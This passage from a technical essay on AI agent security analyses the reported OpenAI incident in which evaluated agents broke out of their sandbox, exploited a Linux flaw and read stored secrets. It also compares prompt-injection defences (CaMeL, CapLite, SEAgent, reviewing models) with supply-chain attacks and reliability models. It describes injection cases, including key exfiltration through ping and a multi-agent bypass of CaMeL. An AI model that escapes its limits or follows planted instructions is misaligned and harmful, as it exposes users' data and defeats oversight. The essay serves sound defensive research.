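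The other reading is that OpenAI hadn't fully applied principles that engineers had known for decades. Least privilege would have ruled out a shared credential with write permission, and economy of mechanism would have kept a large server off the boundary. OpenAI says that fundamentals such as least privilege and isolation remain as vital as ever. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that an internal team had seen unauthorised internet access in May, and that on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation after an alert on 27 June. According to Axios, agents in OpenAI's systems also exploited a recently disclosed Linux flaw and were able to read 956 stored secrets. Faster repairs and narrower access to secrets would have reduced that damage without any new kind of sandbox.

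*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports the second reading more generally. It finds that each of eleven earlier attacks on agents broke at least one established security principle. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because in hindsight people can match almost any successful attack to a neglected principle. A better test is whether a builder could have applied the principle beforehand with reasonable effort. A builder could have done so for the package server, because read-only stores are old technology and evaluators could have prepared the packages in advance.

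I therefore think the second reading better explains how the agents got out. But it doesn't show that applying the principles completely would have contained them. The agents would then have had to attack the virtual-machine software or the network controls directly, and the incident provides little evidence about whether they would have succeeded. There will be more evidence if OpenAI publishes the results of its models' attacks on its rebuild, including how much time the models had and what they were allowed to reach.

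The first reading is also right that mistakes matter more now. Large organisations rarely apply any principle completely, and OpenAI notes that gaps appear through human error or a combination of harmless-looking changes. With human attackers, such a gap might have gone unnoticed for years. When hundreds of agents probe the same environment, a builder has to expect them to find it, so a boundary that people can check completely is now more valuable.

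## Safety functions that have no proven component

At least three functions that agents need have no proven component: telling the user's instructions apart from other text, turning a plain-language request into exact permissions, and tracking which information influenced a model's output. Researchers have proposed designs for all three, but none is proven yet. These functions are counterexamples to Premise 5, which is that builders can assemble all the functions agents need by adapting components that existed before agents did, such as sandboxes, logs and cryptographic libraries.

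### Instructions and data in one text

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a website builds a command by pasting a visitor's name into "find the customer called ...". A visitor who types a name followed by more SQL can make the database run that SQL too. Programmers can prevent this completely with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a fixed command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The database never treats that value as a command, even if it contains SQL.

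A language model has no such blank. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates the probability of each possible next token:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The user's request and a stranger's file reach the model in the same sequence of tokens. A developer can put markers around the file, but the markers are also tokens in that sequence. Training can make the model more likely to ignore instructions between the markers, but it can't guarantee that the model will.

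David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. In one of his examples, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line of text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may obey it.

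He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only make the attack on a language model rarer and less harmful. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

David C therefore recommends safeguards outside the model that follow fixed rules. One simple rule he relays is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This is strict for a coding agent, which would lose access to a private repository as soon as it read a stranger's bug report about that repository.

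Perfect separation of instructions from data wouldn't solve the whole problem, because agents often need to follow instructions they find. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a tool's documentation, which is useful only if it changes the agent's behaviour. They compare this to a web page that loads scripts from other sites. A browser knows which address a script came from and runs it with limited rights, but an agent often can't tell where an instruction came from and has no reliable way to limit its rights while following it. Data can also do harm without containing instructions, for example if an attacker changes the account number on an invoice.

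### Exact policies and reliable labels

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as an untrusted program and enforcing the policy outside it. The reference monitor that enforces the policy can consist of several parts, such as a network proxy and a tool gateway, provided that together they check every action that matters and the agent can't bypass them. The paper recommends minimal, purpose-built parts, so for the monitor it favours small designs over large reused ones. But the monitor needs an exact policy, and both the paper and the IETF's identity draft leave open how to derive one from a user's request.

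Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to post a comment saying the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a code management service. The narrowest policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change while the agent's context may already contain a stranger's text. Clearing the context first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

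Ideally, the formal policy would match the user's words on every decision in every situation the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because a phrase like "sensitive data" has no fixed meaning. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* divides the work into defining the terms, finding restricted forms of language that software can check more reliably, and limiting how much a translation can differ from its source. All three are open research problems.

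Even a precise policy can apply at the wrong level. Claude Code once used command names to decide which shell commands needed approval. It required approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for ping, which tests whether another machine responds. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and ping a machine name that contained them. When the computer looked up that name, the lookup carried the keys to the attacker's server.

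Asking the agent's own model to write the policy hasn't worked well so far. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested three defences of this kind on 15 openly available models, using planted instructions from AgentDojo. Progent has the model write a list of permissions, IPIGuard has it write a graph of planned tool calls, and DRIFT has it write a planned sequence with limits on the details. Ordinary code then enforces the result. Attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models with Progent, 13 with IPIGuard and 11 with DRIFT.

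Larger models didn't write safer policies. Within the Qwen3 family, the success rate of attacks on Progent rose from 3.0% with the smallest model to 14.2% with the largest, partly because the larger models followed planted instructions more readily. None of the 15 models had more than 35 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models might do better.

Information-flow control is also hard to apply to AI agents. It attaches a label to each piece of data, such as "secret" or "from a stranger", and passes the label on to everything computed from that data. This works in an ordinary program because you can tell from the code which inputs affect which outputs. But suppose a coding agent's context contains a public manual, a customer's private file and a stranger's bug report. The model could have used any of them in its next sentence, so the only safe option is to label that sentence both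 "secret" and "from a stranger". Soon everything has every label, and the monitor has to either refuse nearly every action or ignore the labels.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls this labelling sound but possibly too cautious. A system could instead find the messages that affected an answer and regenerate the answer from those alone, so that it needs fewer labels. Researchers could also remove inputs one at a time and measure how the agent's actions change, or study the model's internal workings. These methods only estimate influence, so a monitor that relies on them may miss some of it.

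### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, avoids some of these problems by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to use two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks each tool call against security rules before making it.

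Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested a task that shows how this works. A user wants a summary of the job applicants in a database sent to a colleague, Julie, on the messaging service Slack. An attacker has planted a record in the database with an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. A single CaMeL agent would handle the task as follows:

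1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program that queries the database, has the result summarised and sends the summary to Julie. It never sees the records.
2. The interpreter runs the query, stores the records and labels them as untrusted and private.
3. The quarantined model summarises the records. It may be taken in by the planted instruction, but it can't send anything.
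4. The interpreter gives the summary the same labels as the records.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks whether the rules let Julie read data with those labels.

The program never emails the attacker because it has no step that sends email. But the attacker can still affect the summary, perhaps by making a weak applicant look strong. If the privileged model wrote a branch that depends on untrusted data, that data can also determine which path the program takes.

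CaMeL reuses ideas rather than an implementation. Information-flow labels and separate privileges have been studied for decades, but the interpreter is new code and is part of the trusted computing base.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. When Xu and colleagues later tested CaMeL on 15 models, only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on a single small model. But the agents completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defence, and used more than three times as many tokens.

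Much of that loss came from models that couldn't write working programs. For eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of attempts failed to produce a working program, even after up to ten rounds of repair. Granite-4.2-8B failed in 68% of attempts, and the share of tasks it completed under attack fell from 56.0% to 7.3%. Gemma-4-12B nearly always produced a working program, and its completion rate under attack fell only from 63.4% to 55.5%.

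The figures for tasks under attack should be read with some caution. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that some of AgentDojo's planted texts replace information the task needs. In one case the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attack overwrites the bill, so no agent could pay it correctly. This lowers the scores of every defence, and of agents with no defence.

CaMeL reduces task completion less with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent in a multi-agent system its own CaMeL protection and tested the system on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points with the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers also had to specify the exact format of each tool's results in advance, because the privileged model writes code to process results it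 hasn't seen.

Most of the remaining failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can take an extra step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths its program already contains. This is a serious limit for a coding agent, which can't plan how to fix a failing test until it has read the error message, and that message may contain text from an untrusted third-party package.

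### Where CaMeL's guarantee stops

Peters-Gill and colleagues split the applicant task among three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2. One queried the database, another coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The coordinating agent's program inserted the summary into a request for the messaging agent to send it to Julie. The messaging agent treated all of that text as its user's request, so its privileged model read the instruction planted in the summary and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

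Each agent had followed its own rules, but the integration code turned untrusted data into a trusted instruction when one agent called another. The researchers fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and by having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and zero with the two channels. The extra protection lowered task completion on the maintenance benchmark by another 3.2 points.

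The interpreter also has known gaps. Suppose a program sets a variable to "not urgent" and changes it to "urgent" only if a stranger's email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the variable stays "not urgent" and may keep its trusted label, even though its value depends on the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version inherits this type of error. They also report a criticism of CaMeL for retrying failed programs, because a series of failures that depend on the security rules can reveal information.

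*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) traces other weaknesses to writing plans in a restricted form of Python. Python is harder to analyze because variables can change type, errors can redirect a program and programs can inspect themselves. The paper proposes using a small language designed for security instead, with labels built into its types. Reuse and small design conflict again here, because a small language would be easier to check, but models have seen far more Python and would probably write more programs that don't run in the new language. CaMeL already fails many tasks because the model's programs don't run.

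### Rules that no model writes

Mandatory access control is an older way to restrict programs, in which an administrator sets rules that neither users nor their programs can override. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a version for agents called SEAgent. It assigns fixed labels to each agent, tool and database, and records in a graph how information moves between them. Its rules allow some paths through the graph, block some and require the user's approval for others.

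Their example is an agent that controls a smart home. Guests can leave messages, but only the owner may open the front door. A guest might write a message telling the agent to open it. A rule could block any path from guests' messages to the tool that opens the door, however persuasive the message is. Unlike with CaMeL, the agent doesn't have to fix its plan in advance, so it can react to what it reads. But the labels apply to whole tools rather than to single values, so the rule could also block the agent when the owner wants it to read the messages and then let in a guest waiting outside.

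Ji and colleagues report that no attack in their tests succeeded and that SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. They measured security on one pair of benchmarks and task completion on another, so these results don't show how many tasks the rules would keep an agent from completing on the benchmarks where they stopped attacks. SEAgent also assumes that tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their permissions only when outside input prompts them to, but neither assumption held in OpenAI's July incident.

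Xu and colleagues use fixed rules differently in their own defence, CapLite. It first uses each tool's name and description to classify the tool as one that reads or one that changes something. The model must then commit to every change it will make before it reads any untrusted data. A small checker allows a change without confirmation only if every recipient, amount, object and destination appears in the user's request. Otherwise, the user has to confirm the change.

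| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

These results come from CapLite's own designers and a single benchmark. The designers also tested eight of the models with parts of the design removed. Without the checker, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When the model could add changes after reading data, 53 succeeded. The design therefore needs both the checker and the fixed plan, but the checker matters more.

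CapLite guarantees only that injected text can't add a change or redirect one. The text can still alter a date or the wording of a message. For a coding agent, the wording includes the code itself, so CapLite, like OAuth, would allow a repair that contains a back door.

### The case for models that judge meaning

Fixed rules can't detect a back door in an agent's code because they don't assess what code or text means. An agent can use the same tool call with the same permissions to submit a good fix or a harmful one. A rule can stop an agent from emailing a stranger, but it can't detect that an email gives a colleague false information. Catching these problems requires understanding the content, and people don't have time to check everything an agent writes.

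Rules can also fail. Someone has to write them, and even a precise rule can be wrong, as the exemption for ping was. Rules strict enough to stop nearly every attack block so much ordinary work that users will look for a way around them. Xu and colleagues' agents completed fewer than half as many tasks with either CaMeL or CapLite as with no defense.

Some model-based checks have done very well in tests. In *PromptArmor* (2025), a model looks for planted instructions in what an agent reads. When GPT-4.1 did this, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 54.53% of attacks without a defence. Models are also becoming harder to mislead. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent tests, planted instructions succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1 but in none with GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL.

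Developers already combine both approaches. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Claude Code uses a model to assess actions, in addition to its permission rules and optional sandbox. OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines tool calls that need extra permissions and can block risky ones or ask the user to confirm them.

OpenAI claims that this second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the July incident. OpenAI also reports that in some experiments, the production version of Codex, with its usual instructions, reduced the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of the earlier level. It describes both results as preliminary, and its report omits how many runs it tested and how often the reviewer would have flagged harmless actions. The agents also hadn't faced this reviewer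 during the incident, so the retrospective test can't show how they would have adapted to it.

### Why a good score is not a specification

The main reply to this case is that nobody has a written statement of what a reviewing model should allow, because the model is there to make the judgements that people couldn't write down as rules. An ordinary reference monitor can have such a statement, so a builder can test the monitor against it and sometimes prove that it complies. Testing a reviewing model can measure how often it was right on a set of examples but can't establish that it will be right on the next one.

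Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that refuses forbidden actions 99% of the time. If attempts were independent, it would have about a 37% chance of stopping 100 in a row and less than a 1% chance of stopping 500. Real attackers can reuse wording that works. Reviewing models are exposed to the same kind of attack as the agent because they read text that an attacker may have written. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers got past both a model and the guard model checking it by preparing a separate attack for each. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading too much into GPT-5.5's perfect score, because attacks succeeded against every leading model tested in a large public competition.

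This reply shows that a reviewing model shouldn't be the only barrier, but such a model can still be useful. A reviewer that catches nine out of ten hidden back doors helps a team that would otherwise catch five, even if nobody can specify what it looks for. The objection is strongest where a fixed rule could do the same job. For example, a builder who wants to keep an agent off the internet should disconnect it rather than ask a model to judge each request.

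### Conditions for a new mechanism

Since agents need some functions without proven components, builders have to decide when to trust something new. A new mechanism should add restrictions without replacing a proven one. If S is the set of actions the sandbox allows and N is the set the new mechanism allows, the agent should be able to perform only

S ∩ N

the actions that both allow. Everything the sandbox refused before remains impossible, however badly the new mechanism works. Hybrid key exchange follows the same reasoning when it adds a new method and keeps the old one. CaMeL can meet this condition if the whole agent still runs in a sandbox.

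A reviewing model often breaks this condition without anyone noticing. If the reviewer can approve calls that the sandbox would block, the agent can perform any action that either one allows. Each mistaken approval then gives the agent more access. It is safer if the reviewer can refuse a call or pass it to a person but can't grant permission by itself. The new mechanism also mustn't weaken the sandbox from within, so it should run separately and hold only the credentials it needs.

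The mechanism should also fail closed, which means that the action doesn't happen if the mechanism crashes, runs out of time or can't decide. In Xu and colleagues' results, when a model writes a bad CaMeL program, the program usually fails to run and the user loses a task, but a bad Progent policy can let an attack through. Users who lose too many tasks will turn the mechanism off. Failures can also be useful warnings, since David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal one early.

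Finally, builders should be able to test the mechanism by itself. They can give CaMeL's interpreter hostile programs written by hand and check every label without running a model. Xu and colleagues wrote a separate program that derived CapLite's rules again from the recorded requests, checked every action in 25,452 runs, and found no violations. A reviewing model meets this condition only partly, because its score on one set of examples may not hold for another. Passing tests in isolation isn't enough, as the three CaMeL agents showed, so builders have to repeat the tests after joining the parts.

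A team could meet these conditions when adding a reviewing model to its coding agent. The reviewer would read each proposed change after the agent had finished, with no tools and no access to the repository's credentials. It could hold a change back, but a person would still have to approve every change it let through. If it gave no clear answer within ten minutes, the change would wait. Before relying on the reviewer, the team could hide back doors in a few hundred old changes and count how many it found and how many harmless changes it held back. The team would need to repeat the test whenever the provider replaced the model.

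## Shared components and failures that strike together

Premise 6 is that reused layers of protection do not all fail together. A flaw in a library that thousands of organisations run exposes all of them at once, as Log4Shell did. It can also defeat several protections within one organisation if they all use that library. The owner of a coding agent can't prevent flaws in popular libraries, but can decide how much code and how many people and credentials the layers around the agent share.

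### Heartbleed and xz

Heartbleed, a missing length check in OpenSSL, became public on 7 April 2014. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) cites an estimate that 24–55% of popular websites using TLS were exposed. At the time, OpenSSL had no full-time developers, no release plan and about $2,000 a year in donations, and hardly any of the many organisations that depended on it paid for anyone to check it.

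*TLS hardening* (2014) explains that operating systems' general defences against memory errors didn't help because OpenSSL managed its own memory for speed. This in effect switched off a layer of protection beneath the library. Owners could easily fix the fault by installing a new version or rebuilding the old one without the faulty feature, but they also had to replace their private keys, because any that had leaked stayed compromised.

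The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, was deliberate. According to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025), a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful patches in late 2021. From early 2022 the lead maintainer, Lasse Collin, came under sustained social pressure, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) dates the first malicious change to 22 January 2024 and the first release containing it to 24 February. Only eight of Jia Tan's changes were malicious.

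Andres Freund revealed the backdoor on 29 March, 34 days after that release. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) explains that it let an attacker run code with full administrator rights. It received the maximum severity score. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). That number shows how widely a backdoor in XZ could have spread, not how many machines ran the two bad releases.

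XZ earned its good record under Collin, so that record was no evidence about releases by a new maintainer. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) argues that a rule requiring two of three parties to sign each release would have made the XZ attack harder. The attacker would have had to steal a second key or get the backdoor past another reviewer. An attack on a popular AI tool in 2026 showed how such a rule can fail.

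### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Teams also run it as a proxy between their agents and the models, where it holds the API keys for all the model services. The security firm Socket says LiteLLM is downloaded about 23 million times a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

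On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials. PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, blocked them after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build process. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that a criminal group had compromised Trivy five days earlier. In August, researchers linked an archive of data stolen in the March attack to 2,488 company domains.

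LiteLLM then tightened its release process by signing its container images and letting only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, publish releases (IT-Administrator, *LiteLLM*). But on 21 October its own release system built, signed and published another malicious version. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads in the roughly two hours before PyPI removed that version.

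The attack began with the master key to an internal agent platform, which somebody at LiteLLM had put in a public repository on 27 May. The team noticed and removed the file containing the key but never revoked the key itself. On 10 October, an attacker used it to reach the platform and took a GitHub token with owner rights over all the company's repositories. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) explains that the attacker also used this access to steal two engineers' tokens. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

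The security controls beaten in the LiteLLM attack weren't independent, because one stolen token led to the others. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM (2026) wrote that the attacker had to beat "multiple independent security controls", but it later added a note that parts of the post were inaccurate or incomplete. The signature would have passed a user's check because the compromised release system had produced it.

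### The beta-factor model

Suppose each of two layers has a probability p = 0.01 of failing on a given day. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same day with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The beta-factor model, from reliability engineering, instead assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both layers, and that the rest are independent. The probability that both fail is then about

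βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If a tenth of failures share a cause, this gives

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

which is about eleven times the figure for independent layers.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both layers fail | Reduction in risk from the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 100 times |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 50 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 2 times |
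| 1 | 0.0100 | None |

Ariane 5's two inertial units are an example of the last row, because they ran the same software and stopped for the same reason.

When β is 0.1, the shared cause accounts for over 90% of the remaining risk. A third layer with the same weakness would lower the risk only from 0.0011 to 0.0010, while reducing β to 0.01 would lower it to 0.0002. Removing something the layers share therefore often reduces risk more than adding another layer.

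β is hard to know for an agent's protections because nobody keeps the kind of failure records that engineers use to estimate it for industrial equipment. Testing won't establish it either when the required failure rate is extremely low. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such rates, and that the subjective arguments for independence aren't strong enough to replace experiments.

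Any such estimate is too optimistic when the system faces an attacker. A β of 0.1 means that one in ten past failures had a shared cause, but those failures happened by chance. An attacker who knows that two layers use the same library will search it for flaws first, so a much larger share of successful attacks will defeat both layers.

An attacker who gets past the first layer unnoticed can also stay there and wait for the second to fail. The figure of 0.0001 applies only if both layers must fail on the same day, because somebody repairs each one by the next. If the attacker can wait, the chance that the second layer fails at least once in the next 100 days is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At LiteLLM, the attacker had owner access for eleven days before the malicious release, and the company loosened its approval rule during that time. The change removed an obstacle, though nobody has shown that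 the attacker was waiting for it.

### Writing a second implementation

One proposal for reducing β is to write the same protection twice. A team could have two programmers write separate permission checkers for its agent, and allow an action only if both checkers allow it. In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and they published the full results in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another, to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

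Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times. It actually happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson attribute this mistake to a lack of understanding of numerical analysis, not to the specification. They suggest that shared faults in general may arise because some parts of a problem are harder than others, but they leave the question open. They stress that multiple versions can still improve reliability, but by less than the assumption of independence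 predicts. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, since the programmers were mostly inexperienced and no program was much longer than 1,000 lines.

AI makes a second implementation easy to produce, but that implementation isn't independent of the first. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated an earlier experiment with 48 programs that five coding agents wrote in three languages. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same mistake about which circle encloses three points.

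Ron and colleagues nonetheless recommend the method, because a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved about 43% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

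None of these experiments included an attacker, who could find a request that both checkers wrongly allow and send it every time. Two checkers also enforce the same policy, so they will both apply a bad rule. A second checker is more useful during development, when the team can run both on millions of requests, investigate every disagreement and then install only one. This finds the faults that the two programs don't share, without adding code to the finished system. A second layer at run time is more likely to help if it works differently, for example by removing a network route instead of checking each request.

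### When a second layer reduces risk

Economy of mechanism seems to conflict with layered defence, because every layer adds code that may contain flaws. Whether a layer is worth adding depends on three probabilities over some period, such as a year:

- p is the chance that an attacker gets past the first layer.
- q is the chance that the second layer then fails too.
- a is the chance that the second layer itself gives an attacker a new way to do the same harm.

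With one layer the risk is p. With two it is about pq + a, so the second layer reduces risk when

a < p(1 − q)

If p is 0.01 and q is 0.1, the new layer does more harm than good once it adds a risk above 0.009. If the layers share so much that q is 0.9, that limit falls to 0.001.

Economy of mechanism matters most for code that can cause harm by itself. If a filter can only refuse requests and holds no credentials, an attacker who takes it over still mostly has to get past the first layer, so a is close to zero even if the filter is fairly large. LiteLLM's scanner had no part in running LiteLLM, but a was high because the scanner evidently ran where a compromised copy could reach credentials for publishing releases. A scanner on a separate machine, with only a copy of the code, would have found the same flaws without putting those credentials at risk.

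Another protective feature of LiteLLM could expose secrets. Customers can add guardrails, which are their own checks on requests to a model. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported that if a guardrail returned the whole request as its result, the logs could include the sender's API key. Anyone with access to the logs could then read the key, even though the guardrail could still block bad requests.

### Two network filters for a coding agent

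Suppose a coding agent reaches the internet through a proxy that allows only approved domains, and an attacker has a 0.01 chance of getting data past the proxy in a year. The team is considering adding a second filter. All the numbers here are invented.

In the first design, the second filter is another copy of the same proxy on the company's gateway. The same administrator manages both and loads the same list onto them. Most flaws and mistakes would affect both, so β is 0.8. The second copy also decrypts traffic and holds credentials, which adds a risk of 0.002.

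In the second design, the other filter is a packet filter on a separate machine. It passes only connections from the proxy to the network addresses of approved services, without interpreting web requests. Another administrator manages it from a separate account. In this design, β is 0.1. Since the packet filter holds no credentials and can't read encrypted traffic, it adds a risk of only 0.0005.

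| | Same code and administrator | Different code and administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters fail | 0.0080 | 0.0011 |
| Risk that the second filter adds | 0.0020 | 0.0005 |
| Total, compared with 0.0100 for one filter | 0.0100 | 0.0016 |

The second copy of the proxy removes a little risk but adds just as much. The packet filter cuts the chance of a successful attack to about a sixth. If the agent finds a way around the proxy, the filter blocks its direct connections. If an attacker takes over the proxy, the filter still restricts the proxy to approved addresses. An approved address may also serve unapproved websites, though, because many unrelated sites share addresses at large hosting companies.

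Having two administrators helps only if one intrusion can't compromise both accounts. At LiteLLM, two engineers' accounts were enough to publish a release, and the attacker obtained both tokens through the same stolen access. The team should keep the two administrators' credentials in different systems, ideally on hardware devices that don't allow them to be exported.

Two network filters may still share a policy. If both allow Anthropic's service address, the attack on Claude Cowork passes through both. The second administrator should therefore use the agent's tasks to work out which addresses it needs, instead of copying the first administrator's list. A package server that both filters trust is another shared weakness. This also matters for OpenAI's plan to have separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster.

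### What common components ask of their users

The argument for shared components is that many people examine them, one fix protects everyone who installs it, and public disclosure lets users act. LiteLLM's compromise in March was discovered after a malicious version crashed the computer of Callum McMahon, a researcher at another company. The company behind LiteLLM then paid for an outside audit and started a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws.

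But popularity also attracts attackers. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that Jim Fan, an AI director at Nvidia, recommended lean custom code over long chains of dependencies after the March attack. LiteLLM itself benefited from this approach in May, when attackers published a malicious version of a Python package from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was safe because it sends ordinary web requests to Mistral's service instead of using the package. Fan's advice suits simple functions like sending web requests, but it would be bad advice for TLS or any other cryptography.

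To benefit from a shared component, a user has to do some work, starting with an inventory of every component, including those that other components install. LiteLLM warned that agent frameworks and MCP servers could have installed its malicious versions without the user asking for LiteLLM. Even with an inventory, the user must work out whether a flaw matters, because a product may not use the affected part of a library. *Impact assessment for vulnerabilities in open-source software libraries* (2015) describes this assessment as slow and prone to error. The inventory should also record which credentials each component can reach, since LiteLLM told its users in October to replace all of them.

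Reading the source code isn't enough to rule out malware. The official source for LiteLLM's October release was clean, and only the packages built from a lookalike repository contained malware. In *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), participants at a government meeting on software supply chains noted that users of open-source software have to trust both the code and the process that delivers it.

Users should also pin versions, by installing an exact version and checking its hash, so that they don't install a new release unknowingly. In March, people who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it pinned its dependencies. In October, anyone who installed the image labelled "latest" during the attack received the malicious version.

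Pinning a version conflicts with updating promptly. After the March attack, version 1.82.6 was the newest one known to be clean. But *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) disclosed several vulnerabilities, one of them critical, that the company had fixed only in version 1.83.0. A user who stayed on 1.82.6 was protected from the malicious releases but exposed to those vulnerabilities.

A short delay solves part of the problem. Waiting one day before installing a new release would have avoided all three of LiteLLM's malicious versions, although avoiding the xz backdoor would have taken 34 days. With Heartbleed, each day of delay in installing the fix left a server open to a publicly known attack. A coding agent's owner could therefore wait a week before installing ordinary releases but install security fixes within a day. Since an attacker can call a malicious release a security fix,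 someone outside the project should confirm the flaw before the owner installs the fix.

Updating doesn't make stolen credentials safe, so users also have to revoke them quickly and completely. Trivy's maker replaced its credentials after an earlier breach, but took several days to do it. It said the attacker could have used a still-valid credential to steal the new ones.

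## What reviewers and auditors gain

A user who keeps an inventory of components, pins their versions and records which credentials each can reach has already gathered much of what a security reviewer needs. The reviewer must still decide whether this evidence supports a particular claim about the agent. Engineers in other industries often document this decision in an assurance case.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

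An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the argument is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British law has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

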